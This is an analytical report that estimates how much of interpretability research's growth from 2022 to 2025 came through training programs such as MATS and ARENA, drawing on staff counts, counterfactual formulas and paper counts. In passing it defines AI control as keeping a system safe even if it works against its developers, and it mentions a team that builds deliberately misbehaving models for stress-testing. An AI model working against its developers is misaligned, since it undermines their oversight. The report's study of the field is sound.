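# Estimating how much of interpretability's growth, 2022 to 2025, came through training programs

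## What has to be estimated

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behavior by studying its internal computations or representations. Training uses data to adjust a network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs are right. Because nobody writes the rules the network follows, engineers can build a system that translates or writes code without knowing how it does so. In 2022, a handful of teams at companies and nonprofits worked on this problem, and there was also an older academic literature. By 2025, the field had hundreds of people.

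Over the same years, many newcomers passed through training programs. These are time-limited courses, fellowships or mentorship schemes outside a university degree that prepare people for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. The share of interpretability's growth that came through these programs depends on whether we count the new researchers who attended one or those who would be missing from the field if the programs had never existed. The second number may be far smaller.

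### The field in 2022

Much of the growth took place in mechanistic interpretability. Narrowly, the term means reverse-engineering a network's internal mechanisms. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the area, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that defining it was "an annoyingly fuzzy question", and began by comparing it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In a standard example, a language model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some of its components find an earlier "A", others attend to whatever followed it, and together they explain the prediction. More loosely, the term covers the research community that formed around this aim, or all interpretability work on language models. Researchers disagree about its scope, which affects any count of papers.

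Chris Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in public in 2020 in a series of posts by researchers at OpenAI (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024, *Mechanistic?*). He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits inside image-recognition networks from the then dominant method of highlighting the pixels that influenced an output. Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic, another AI company, and in 2021 the work turned to language models. Academics in natural language processing had already been publishing analyses of the inside of language networks since 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and their main conference gave interpretability its own track in 2020. The newer community mostly shared its results on blogs, forums and chat servers until mid-2023, and many of the academics did not know it existed.

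This history affects the estimate because growth depends on the starting count. Someone who counts only company teams in 2022 will start with a low number and find a lot of growth. Some of that growth will be relabelling. For example, a professor who has studied language networks since 2017 and adopts the word "mechanistic" in 2023 is not new to the field.

Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (16 November 2022) listed five organizations working on the topic (Anthropic, Conjecture, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research), along with many academic and independent researchers. It attributed "a substantial fraction" of recent growth to new teams at organizations. The number of independent researchers was also growing, though it was harder to count, and most of the work happened outside universities. The post summarizes conversations among researchers and is not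 a systematic count, and Conjecture was hiring at the time. Still, it shows that people in the field already saw company hiring as a large source of growth before most of today's training programs had started. It also gives a reason for wanting such programs, since waiting for people to advance through academia looks like a poor plan if powerful AI is near.

### The training programs

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a 12-week research fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. It began in late 2021. MATS's *Summer 2022* reports that the first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. MATS's *Winter 2023* reports that the next cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, and that some fellows organized study groups on mechanistic interpretability. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) listed Nanda among the mentors in its call for that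 cohort.

AI Safety Camp is a three-month online program in which teams work on a chosen project. It is older than MATS; in early 2025 it said it had been running for seven years.

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is an in-person course in London that teaches machine learning engineering and now lasts four to five weeks. Its second round, in May 2023, had 30 teaching days, nine of them on transformers (the network design behind current language models) and their mechanistic interpretability.

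SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is a part-time, remote program that matches aspiring researchers with mentors for three-month projects. According to SPAR (2023), it started at the University of California, Berkeley, in spring 2023 with 38 participants, so it did not contribute to the field as it stood in 2022.

Smaller programs included REMIX, a month-long program on the mechanistic interpretability of transformers that Redwood Research ran in the winter of 2022–23. Unusually, it trained people only for interpretability. MATS has had 631 participants since late 2021, according to its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. But MATS's tracks now range from AI governance to biosecurity, so that total doesn't measure how many people it sent into interpretability.

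### Three routes, one person

Researchers enter the field through training programs, universities and direct hiring by AI companies, and credit is hard to divide because the same person can take more than one route. A hypothetical researcher begins a PhD in machine learning in 2020, spends the summer of 2023 as a MATS fellow and joins an AI company's interpretability team in 2024. Her university taught her machine learning, MATS gave her a first interpretability project, and the company created her post and pays her salary. If each counted her, the combined total would be three new researchers, although the field gained only one.

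Real careers look much like hers. Marius Hobbhahn did a PhD in machine learning, joined the MATS cohort of winter 2022–23 and then became head of Apollo Research, a safety organization in London. MATS lists Johannes Treutlein as a fellow in 2022, before his PhD at CHAI, a research center at Berkeley, and his post at Anthropic from 2024. Combining MATS with a PhD is not rare. Of the 60 scholars in the summer 2023 cohort, 10% were in a PhD program and another 13% already had a doctorate, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues, who reviewed that cohort for MATS.

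The programs also overlap with one another. ARENA advertises that its alumni have gone on to become MATS scholars, so adding up alumni lists counts some people twice. The remedy is to record only whether each researcher attended at least one program before starting in the field. The shares of the three routes will still add up to more than 100%.

### Participation share and counterfactual share

Net growth is the number of people working in the field at the end of a period minus the number at the start, or equivalently entries minus exits. The participation share is the fraction of net growth made up of people who attended a program, regardless of how much the program helped them. Suppose a field grows from 100 people to 300 in three years, and the number of program graduates among them rises from 10 to 90. Net growth is 200, graduates make up 80 of it, and the participation share is 40%.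 (These numbers and those in the examples below are invented.)

Saphra and Wiegreffe make a claim of this kind, without a number, when they call MATS "a key point of entry" for people who come to interpretability from outside machine learning. Their claim is about how people entered the field, not whether they would have found another way in without MATS.

The counterfactual share covers that separate matter. It is the fraction of net growth that would be missing had the programs not existed. The basic formula is:

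counterfactual share = participation share × (1 − chance of entering anyway) × (1 − chance of replacement) + spillovers

Each factor removes graduates whose places in the field would have been filled without the programs. Some would have become interpretability researchers anyway, through a PhD or a job application. The rest would have done something else, but an employer with an open post might have hired someone equally good instead, which is what replacement means here. The chance of replacement therefore applies only to graduates who would not have entered the field anyway.

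A replacement counts only if they come from outside the field, because an interpretability researcher who moves from another team leaves a vacancy there. If the only available substitute is clearly weaker, the formula treats the post as lost, even though the headcount has not changed.

With a participation share of 40%, a 50% chance of entering anyway, a 50% chance of replacement and no spillovers, the result is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%. Out of 200 researchers, 80 would be program graduates, and 40 of those would have entered the field anyway. Employers would have filled 20 of the other 40 posts with equally good people, so without the programs the field would have 20 fewer researchers.

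The result depends heavily on the two chances. With the same participation share, it is 1.6%, or about three people, if both chances are 80%, and 25.6%, or 51 people, if both are 20%. Even a perfect record of who attended which program would not narrow this range.

Spillovers are growth that a program causes among people who never attended it, for example through its graduates' papers, tools or new organizations. A graduate might found a laboratory that hires ten interpretability researchers from outside the programs, five of whom would otherwise have worked on something else. If the laboratory would not exist without the program, those five add 2.5 percentage points to the counterfactual share in a field that grew by 200 researchers. Large spillovers can raise the counterfactual share above the participation share, which is otherwise its upper limit.

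Apollo Research may be a real example. Hobbhahn writes in a testimonial for MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the program let future colleagues get to know one another's work. This is one founder's belief, published on a page meant to attract applicants. AI Safety Camp also lists two of Apollo's founders among its alumni, so adding up the spillovers each program claims could count Apollo twice.

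### Arriving early

A graduate who would have entered the field anyway might have taken another year to do it. The program's effect on that person is acceleration. Ariel Gil, whose work on AI standards started as an AI Safety Camp project, guessed in January 2025 that without the camp he would have started working full-time in the field "at least 1 year later". His guess illustrates this effect, though his work is not in interpretability and the guess appeared in the camp's fundraiser.

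The basic formula gives no credit for acceleration, which needs a formula of its own:

extra people in the field at any date = yearly graduates who would have entered anyway × d

Here d is how many years early the programs bring these people into the field. If 60 such people a year arrive half a year early, the field is larger by 60 × 0.5 = 30 people. On 31 December, for example, the field includes 30 people who started since July and would not yet have arrived without a program. Those who started before July would have arrived by then anyway. A year later the surplus is still 30, because the first 30 would have arrived by then without a program. The surplus grows only if the programs take in more people each year or bring them in earlier, and it lasts only while the programs keep running. The formula also holds only if the early arrivals fill posts that would otherwise have been empty for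 those months.

In the field that grew by 200, 40 graduates would have entered anyway, about 13 a year. If the programs brought them in half a year earlier, roughly seven of them would not have entered yet without the programs. Adding those seven to the 20 who would never have entered raises the programs' share of the growth from 10% to about 13%. To avoid counting anyone twice, "anyway" has to mean "eventually" in the first formula, and only the second formula should account for the delay.

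### The order of work

The estimate begins with a count of the field at the start and end of the period, using the same definition of who belongs to it. The count can be in people or in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one full-time person. SPAR projects typically take 5 to 20 hours a week, so four participants working ten hours each count as four people but about one FTE.

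The next step is to trace how the people in the count entered interpretability, using alumni records and surveys of current researchers. This gives the participation share, which is the fraction of them who went through a training program.

The third step is to estimate what would have happened without the programs, both to the graduates and to the jobs they took. Asking graduates is easy, but a better method is to study near-miss applicants, whom a program rejected although they scored close to the admission cutoff. With enough of them, a researcher can use a regression discontinuity, which estimates a program's effect by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff. The two groups are nearly alike when they apply, so the program probably caused any difference in how many later work in the field. This comparison doesn't measure how many of the graduates' jobs other people would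 have filled, which depends on how many other good candidates employers had and whether universities and companies would have expanded without the programs.

The last step is to put the pieces into the two formulas, with a range for each uncertain number.

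## Counting researchers by organization

The most direct way to measure the field is to list the organizations that do interpretability research and add up their staff. No official register exists, so whoever counts has to find the organizations, decide what each one works on and guess how many people do it. Public information is enough, and anyone can check the result line by line. However, team pages show who works at an organization now, and the estimate also requires knowing who worked there in 2022.

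### How the count works

Stephen McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, applied this method to technical AI safety, a wider field that overlaps with interpretability. He counted only researchers working to reduce existential risk from advanced AI (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). His count therefore excludes a linguist who studies language networks out of scientific curiosity.

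For each organization, he preferred a web page that listed its researchers. He also asked people who worked there, counted publication authors and, as a last resort, used LinkedIn. He counted in FTEs and gave each estimate a lower and an upper bound. For Anthropic, he estimated 15 researchers, with low confidence and a range of 5 to 40. The estimates add up to 277, which he rounded to 300, and the bounds add up to 99 and 558. Adding up the bounds overstates the uncertainty unless all the guesses err in the same direction. For comparison, he collected other estimates from that year, which put technical AI safety at 100 to 200 people.

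McAleese (2025) repeated the exercise three years later in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which gives each organization a founding year, one research category and a number of FTEs. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organization's output, and calls the final figure "an intuitive guess". This time he gave no bounds. The rows add up to 629 FTEs. Organizations that were still active account for 604 of these, which he rounds to 600.

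To get a figure for each earlier year, he added up the staff of the organizations that existed at the time. He then fitted a curve to the totals from 2010 to 2025, which rises by 21% a year. His two counts, 300 and then 600 three years later, imply faster growth of about 26% a year. The 21% depends on his assumption about past staff numbers, and in 2022 he got 28% with a different assumption.

The two totals also cover different categories of people. The 2022 count has an "Other" row of 80 people: independent researchers, master's and PhD students, and participants in programs such as MATS. McAleese reached that figure by looking up about six months of authors on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, after a reader, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that many of them were already counted under their employers. The 2025 table has no such row. Without it, the 2022 total is 197, and the field has tripled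 instead of doubling. Some of that increase comes from better searching, because the 2025 list includes groups that existed in 2022 but that he had not listed then.

McAleese counted people who were still in a training program as part of the field in 2022, but mostly did not in 2025. Comparing the two totals directly therefore makes growth look smaller, and the 2025 total omits some of the people whose route into the field matters here.

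### The interpretability rows

McAleese did not publish a separate analysis of interpretability, but his 2025 table makes one possible. Ten organizations carry that category.

| Organization | Founding year in the table | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| David Bau's group | 2022 | 12 |
| Max Tegmark's group | 2022 | 5 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
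| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |
| Total | | 122 |

Bau and Tegmark lead university groups, and the rest are companies and nonprofits. The 122 FTEs are about a fifth of the active total.

This figure overcounts some researchers and misses others, because each organization gets only one category. All 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers count as interpretability researchers, although the company does other safety work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), an annotated list of research projects, names an Anthropic team that stress-tests alignment methods by deliberately producing misbehaving models. A researcher on that team may never study a network's internals.

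Google DeepMind is the reverse case, because its 30 FTEs fall under miscellaneous safety research and the 122 includes none of them. Yet McAleese gave DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team as an example when a reader asked whom he had counted at the large companies. OpenAI and the nonprofit EleutherAI fall under safety research on language models. Apollo Research falls under evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves.

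Lists of AI safety organizations omit most academic groups, including nearly all of the older natural language processing community. More thorough searching only partly solves this. The 2024 review included a search of conference papers for work that safety researchers might have overlooked, yet it still warns that academic work is "unindexed and hard to discover". Paper counts, covered in the next section, capture these researchers better than staff lists do.

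### How many of them were there in 2022?

According to the table, only three of the ten organizations existed in 2022: Anthropic and the two university groups. Their 2022 headcounts are assumptions, and these affect the answer more than any error in the 2025 figures discussed so far.

In his 2025 analysis, McAleese counted every organization at its current staff size for every year since its founding. This puts Anthropic at 40 people in 2022, Bau's group at 12 and Tegmark's at 5, for a baseline of 57. The growth is 122 − 57 = 65 FTEs.

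He had earlier let organizations grow in a straight line. As he described that model in 2025, each one starts with a single FTE. Anthropic goes from 1 in 2021 to 40 in 2025, which is 39 ÷ 4 = 9.75 more each year, so it has 10.75 in 2022. The university groups have just started and have one each. The baseline is then about 13 and the growth about 109. (His 2022 post has organizations start from zero, which would make the baseline 10.)

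A third baseline avoids modelling Anthropic at all, because McAleese had estimated its safety staff directly in 2022.

| Assumption | Baseline in 2022 | Growth to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Same staff every year since founding | 57 | 65 |
| Anthropic at 15, university groups at their 2025 size | 32 | 90 |
| Anthropic at 15, university groups at 1 each | 17 | 105 |
| 1 FTE at founding, then a straight line | 13 | 109 |

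The first row is hard to defend. It puts 40 people at Anthropic in a year when McAleese's own count was 15. It also implies that the company's safety teams have hired only replacements since 2021, so all 65 FTEs of growth come from organizations that began in 2023 or 2024. The baseline would then include Johannes Treutlein, a former MATS fellow who joined Anthropic in 2024, and everyone else the company hired in those years, whether or not they had been through a program.

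The straight line is imperfect too, because some organizations grow quickly and then level off, as McAleese acknowledges. A professor may also start a group with several students already in place. Still, McAleese's direct estimate for Anthropic suggests that the true figure is much closer to the lower baselines than to 57.

If 30 of the additional researchers (an invented number) had attended a program, their participation share would be 46% if growth were 65 researchers and 28% if it were 109, even though the programs did the same thing in both cases.

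The baseline is built from 2025 labels, so it also leaves out whatever interpretability work was done in 2022 by organizations that now have other labels, and none of these assumptions fixes that. Of the five organizations on Conjecture's November 2022 list, only Anthropic is labeled interpretability in McAleese's 2025 table. DeepMind and Conjecture are under miscellaneous research, OpenAI is under language models, and Redwood Research is under AI control, which looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its developers. If some interpretability researchers at those four organizations have since moved to other topics, they are exits from the field that the table cannot show, and net growth should be smaller by that number.

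### What readers objected to

The 2025 analysis held each organization's staffing constant over time, and readers noticed the effect on its totals. One reader who was around in 2015 recalled at most 30 people researching existential risk from AI then, while the analysis estimated roughly 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. He explained that DeepMind has 30 safety researchers today, so his method counted 30 there in 2010, the year it was founded.

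The same thing shows up in 2022. The organizations in the 2025 table that existed by then add up to 386 FTEs at their 2025 sizes. His count at the time was 277, even including the 80 people in the "Other" row.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's new series has more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, where the old one had fewer than 50. The reader argued that if each new count adds people who had already been working for years, the latest count is probably missing people too, and the true number could be 50 to 100% higher. McAleese called this a good observation and offered two explanations. He had included more organizations, as the reader suspected, and he had switched from the straight line to constant staffing, which raises past figures even if no new researchers are found. He did not separate the two effects, so the reader's correction is best taken as an upper limit. Applied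 to the interpretability rows, it would raise 122 to between 183 and 244.

The low figures for the large companies also surprised people. One reader thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members, not 30. McAleese replied that he had estimated the size of these teams from their research agendas and publications, and had counted teams working full-time on safety or interpretability. He said his figures might be too low because the companies had grown so fast. He added that many other employees might work on safety part-time, and his method misses them.

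Individual rows can be wrong by a lot. The table listed Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40, until a reader spotted the mistake. It now lists the organization once, with 30. For Truthful AI, a group that studies honesty in language models, the table gives 3 FTEs in every year since 2016, while *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview from 2022, gives about ten people. Errors of this size partly cancel out in a table of 70 organizations, but less so in a list of ten where one company makes up a third of the total.

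### Team sizes at the companies

Because a few employers dominate the count, knowing the size of each company's interpretability team would improve it more than anything else. For three of the four companies below, McAleese's figures cover all technical safety research, so they are only a rough upper limit on the size of the interpretability team. The fourth, Goodfire, is an interpretability company.

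| Company | 2022 (range) | 2025 | What else is known about interpretability there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 (5–40) | 40 | All 40 carry the interpretability label |
| Google DeepMind | 20 (5–60) | 30 | A reader put the whole safety team above 40 |
| OpenAI | 20 (5–50) | 15 | Has an interpretability team within Safety Systems |
| Goodfire | Did not exist | 29 | A start-up; the figure may include business staff |

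OpenAI's apparent fall from 20 to 15 is well within the 2022 range, so it is weak evidence that the company cut back. Anthropic's rise from 15 to 40 is stronger evidence of growth, though the upper bound in 2022 was also 40.

There is more public evidence about the number of interpretability researchers at DeepMind than at the other companies. Neel Nanda leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. According to Google DeepMind's job advertisement *The GDM AGI safety alignment team is hiring for applied interpretability*, a new subteam under Arthur Conmy would at first consist of Conmy and the person hired. The list of outputs in *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) shows that eight people signed the 2025 strategy post from Nanda's team. This gives a sense of the team's size but is not a headcount, because some members may not have signed and some signatories may have come from elsewhere.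 In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda mentions another such team at the company, under Been Kim.

In the strategy post, Google DeepMind's team explains that it has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving concrete safety problems, and that its scope now "includes much non-mech interp work". A count by team name would include all of its members in 2025, while a count by what people do would include only those who still study a model's internal computations or representations. The second count might be lower than a year earlier even if nobody had left.

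### Other headcounts

The 2024 review belongs to a yearly series that sorts people by research topic instead of employer. This avoids the problem of the single category but counts some people more than once. In the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), the editors guessed, with a question mark, that 80 FTEs were trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, at Anthropic, Apollo, DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller organizations. They estimated about 12 at EleutherAI, 15 working on methods that intervene in a network's internal activity, 10 at Timaeus and 5 at a start-up called Leap.

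These figures add up to 122, coincidentally the same total as McAleese's interpretability rows for 2025. If the field grew between 2023 and 2025, the two totals are unlikely to both be right. The 2023 sum is probably too high because the editors warn that their topics overlap, although they lowered it by counting nobody for entries with a question mark in place of a number. McAleese's 2025 total is probably too low because it leaves out DeepMind and OpenAI.

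In 2024 the editors gave "100+" FTEs for interpretability as a whole, 10 to 50 for one popular technique and 10 to 100 for work on high-level concepts, again with overlaps. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a project of the research group Arb Research, gives 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability, the approach that DeepMind's team adopted. The earlier figure of 80 and the 2024 figure of more than 100 do not give a growth rate, because the first covers one research program and the second a whole category. The editors spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two in 2025, so their figures are informed guesses at the order of magnitude. They support an estimate of around one hundred FTEs or somewhat more by 2024.

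Some estimates are higher. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the host Rob Wiblin told Nanda that interpretability had grown from quite a small effort four years earlier to one with "hundreds of people contributing". Wiblin recorded the first part of this two-part interview in July 2025. Nanda did not dispute the number, but Wiblin gave it in an introduction, with no calculation behind it. Contributing is also a looser standard than working full-time. EleutherAI alone had about 50 part-time volunteers in 2023 besides its 12 FTEs. If each gave four hours a week, they would add 50 people to a headcount but only five FTEs. An estimate of 122 FTEs is therefore compatible with hundreds of contributors.

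Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, has estimated that all of AI safety has 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs, but he gave the figure in passing and without a breakdown. McAleese's total for 2025 is 1,100, including 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, even though Kidd supplied some of the data. If interpretability had the same share of Kidd's total as of McAleese's, about 11%, it would have some 220 to 440 FTEs. The share may differ, since the people McAleese missed may well work on other things.

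### A range for the growth

A usable range has to correct the known errors in both years in the same way. The calculation below uses McAleese's figures wherever possible. The fractions are assumptions, because his tables do not divide a company's safety staff by topic.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| **2025** | | |
| Anthropic | 20 (half of its 40) | 40 |
| The other nine interpretability rows | 82 | 82 |
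| Organizations and people missed | 0 | 122 (the rows doubled) |
| Google DeepMind | 8 (the authors of the strategy post) | 30 (its whole row) |
| OpenAI | 4 (a quarter of its 15) | 15 (its whole row) |
| Total | 114 | 289 |
| **2022** | | |
| Anthropic | 7.5 (half of its 15) | 15 |
| Bau's and Tegmark's groups | 2 | 17 |
| DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood and Conjecture, together 62 | 15.5 (a quarter) | 31 (half) |
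| The 80 people under "Other" | 0 | 20 (a quarter) |
| Total | 25 | 83 |
| **Growth** | 89 | 206 |

Interpretability in and around AI safety organizations thus had roughly 25 to 85 FTEs in 2022 and 115 to 290 in 2025, an increase of about 90 to 205. This range compares the low estimates with each other and the high estimates with each other, because most of the uncertainty is about whom to include, and a generous definition adds people in both years. Comparing a generous count for 2022 with a strict one for 2025 would give an increase of only 31.

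The upper end is less secure than the lower end. It assumes that the 2025 table missed half of the interpretability researchers outside DeepMind and OpenAI, and that everyone in those two companies' rows does interpretability. The lower end assumes that no organizations are missing, which is also unlikely, and that Redwood and Conjecture had stopped working on interpretability entirely by 2025. A figure in the lower half of the range, around 130, seems more likely than one near either end. These numbers exclude academics who study networks without any connection to AI safety.

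### Whom to count as one researcher

Part-time researchers should count in proportion to the hours they spend on interpretability. This is McAleese's rule for part-time staff in general, and it also works for people who split their time between topics. An engineer who spends half her week on interpretability and half on evaluations counts as half an FTE for interpretability, whatever her team is called. If the split is unknown, a low and a high estimate are better than a single guess. Someone with two affiliations should count once, with the interpretability hours from both added together.

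PhD students do a large part of the research in university groups, so leaving them out would make universities look smaller than they are. A student counts from when interpretability becomes her main research topic, as the fraction of a full working week she spends on it. Coursework and teaching do not count. A student who later joins a company's interpretability team is not a new entrant, because she was already in the field.

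People attending a training program should be counted separately. A headcount taken during MATS's first full-scale cohort would have included 31 fellows, but at 12 weeks each they amount to about seven FTEs over the year, and some would leave the field afterwards. Counting current fellows as researchers would make the field appear to grow whenever a program admitted more people, and everyone added would by definition be a program participant. Fellows should be included only if they were already working in the field before the program began, or once they have a research post, grant or PhD place that continues after it ends.

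The last rule is to count graduates and growth in the same unit, either people or FTEs, before dividing graduates by growth. Alumni records list people, while the tables above are in FTEs. If 40 former fellows each work half-time on interpretability, they amount to 20 FTEs, so dividing 40 by a growth of 100 FTEs would give a participation share of 40% instead of 20%.

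## Counting researchers from papers

Staff lists miss most of the academics who study the inside of neural networks, but these academics publish papers that carry names, dates and addresses. A count of authors can therefore include the older academic community and show when each person first published on the subject. It misses the many people in interpretability whose work never became a paper.

### From search terms to a headcount

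The count starts with choosing search terms. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) first searched for "mechanistic interpretability" alone, which brought in papers from other sciences, where mechanistic explanation is an old idea. In the medical database PubMed, most of the results were about medicine, including one on modelling brain tumours. Adding "neural networks" lost too many relevant papers, because many researchers do this work without using the name. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka settled on "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning".

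A better list would name both the field and its methods, such as probing (training a small classifier on a network's internal activity to see what information that activity holds), activation patching (changing part of the activity to see whether the output changes) and sparse autoencoders (tools for separating the activity into more readable features). Every added term brings in some irrelevant papers, so somebody has to read a sample of the results and estimate how many are irrelevant.

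Computer scientists publish their main results at conferences, so a count of researchers can start there. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, provide a template for collecting these papers on a large scale. They gathered 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, using CSRankings to choose the conferences and the open databases DBLP and OpenAlex for the records. They compare five broad subfields, such as computer vision, but have no category for interpretability.

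The search for interpretability researchers should cover workshops, preprints and company research pages as well as conferences. Anthropic published its 2023 results on sparse autoencoders as a blog post in its own series, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe "a flurry" of work by others that followed. A search of conferences alone would find many of the researchers who did this later work but miss the Anthropic team. The broader search also requires merging versions of the same work, since a preprint can reappear at a workshop and again at a conference.

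Once the papers are in one list, each author's name has to be matched to a person. The usual errors in a simple automated count are counting one person twice and merging people who share a name. For example, Iván Arcuschin, an organizer of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, also signs as Ivan Arcuschin Moreno, and another organizer, Andrew Lee, may share his name with other authors in the data. Author profiles on OpenReview (the website that handles submissions for many conferences), past coauthors and email addresses settle most such cases, and the rest need checking by hand.

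The count also depends on the threshold for calling an author an interpretability researcher. Suppose a search finds 100 papers with six authors each, or 600 author places in total. (Six was the average in 2019 for computer vision papers with both company and university authors, according to *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021).) If 280 people appear once and another 120 appear at least twice, filling the remaining 320 places, the field has 400 researchers under a one-paper rule, 120 under a two-paper rule, and at most 100 under a first-author rule.

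Each rule also favors some routes into the field over others:

| Rule | Who gets in wrongly | Who gets left out wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One paper | People who helped once, and program fellows who wrote one paper and left | Researchers who do not publish |
| Two papers | Occasional collaborators of a productive group | People who entered recently, including recent program graduates |
| One paper as first author | Students who wrote one paper and changed topic | Supervisors, and engineers at companies whose papers have long author lists |

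No single rule is right, so the count should include the results from all three. It also needs a window longer than a year, because a researcher who publishes in 2021 and 2023 did not leave the field in 2022. Papers from 2021 and 2022 can show who was active at the start, and papers from 2024 and 2025 can show who was active at the end. Each result is a number of people, not full-time equivalents.

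### Three series of paper counts

Published counts stop well short of this procedure. They give numbers of papers, not authors, and each comes from a different search.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and report 3 papers on mechanistic interpretability for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024, nearly an eightfold rise in two years. Papers on "explainable artificial intelligence", a much larger area, roughly doubled over the same period, from 934 to 1,963. However, the mechanistic interpretability counts are inconsistent. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka attribute the 23 papers to a search for "mechanistic interpretability" alone in one passage and to a search for that phrase plus "machine learning" in another. They also report 24 results for the phrase on 17 April 2025, although the three yearly figures already add up to 35. The growth is probably real,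 but these counts are too unreliable to give a precise rate.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analyzed 80,814 papers from the main programs of five conferences: ACL (language), CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (general machine learning). Their software picked keywords from each paper's title and author-supplied keywords, then merged variants of the same term. Mechanistic interpretability was a keyword of 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The 2025 papers came from three of the five conferences.

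Part of that rise comes from the growth of the conferences, which accepted 14,399 papers in 2024 and 19,800 in 2025. The topic's share of all papers grew by a factor of 2.7, from 0.19% to 0.51%. Khanbayov and Kurban give no figure for 2022, so their series has no baseline for growth from 2022 to 2025. They also leave out workshops, where they expect new topics to appear first.

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted papers by conference track instead of by keyword. Authors choose a subject track when they submit to ACL or to EMNLP, the other large conference on natural language processing, and "interpretability and analysis" has been one of the tracks since 2020. The two conferences published 90 papers in this track in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout that period. The track is broader than interpretability as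 defined here because it also includes papers that test a system's behavior or robustness without looking inside it.

| Series | Where | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Web of Science, search phrase | – | 3 | 9 | 23 | – |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Five conferences, keyword | – | – | 13 | 27 | 100 |
| Mosbach and colleagues | ACL and EMNLP, subject track | 90 | – | 160 | – | – |

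(A dash means that the source gives no number for that year.)

The levels in this table cannot be compared. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from a different collection of papers than Khanbayov and Kurban's, so the similarity between them could easily be chance. The gap between 13 and 160 papers in 2023 is more informative. Both searches covered ACL, but Khanbayov and Kurban's found only 13 papers even though it also covered four other conferences. Some of the difference is behavioral work that doesn't belong in the field, and much of the rest is probably work on the inside of networks that its authors called something else.

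It would also be wrong to join the three series into one curve, from 3 papers in 2022 to 100 in 2025, because most of that 33-fold rise would come from changing the search. Growth within a single series is safer to use, but it still measures papers. A paper count can rise without any new researchers if people publish more papers each, move their work from blogs to conferences, or start using a new keyword. The staff-based estimate for AI safety organizations rose by a factor of about 3.5 to 4.6 in three years, while the number of papers matching Khanbayov and Kurban's keyword rose by a factor of 7.7 in two.

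### Workshop submissions

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is closer to the newer community than any main conference. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, by the workshop's program chairs (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), reports 143 submissions for the first edition at ICML 2024, 320 for the second at NeurIPS 2025, and 801 for the third at ICML 2026. It gives no total of accepted papers for 2024 or 2025, so submissions are the only measure that covers both years.

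The submission deadlines for the first two editions were about 15 months apart, so the growth was roughly 90% a year. Some of that growth may come from broader submission rules. The call for the 2024 edition, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, was already open to work on model internals that was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), the organizers advertised an "Expanded Scope" that included any work that helps people understand models.

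Some workshop papers also appear at conferences, so adding workshop figures to conference figures would count those papers twice. The ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted papers that were under review at other venues, but not ones that a conference had already accepted. By the third edition, the organizers welcomed papers already accepted to the main conference, according to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*. The 2026 total therefore includes papers of a kind that the 2024 rules excluded.

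The figures for 2026 fall outside the period, but they give reason for caution in extending the estimate. Papers with a single author rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Submissions by people who were first author on more than one paper rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Both groups of papers scored higher than average on a detector of AI-written text. The chairs think AI tools are "likely" behind a good deal of the recent growth, though they did not try to measure how much.

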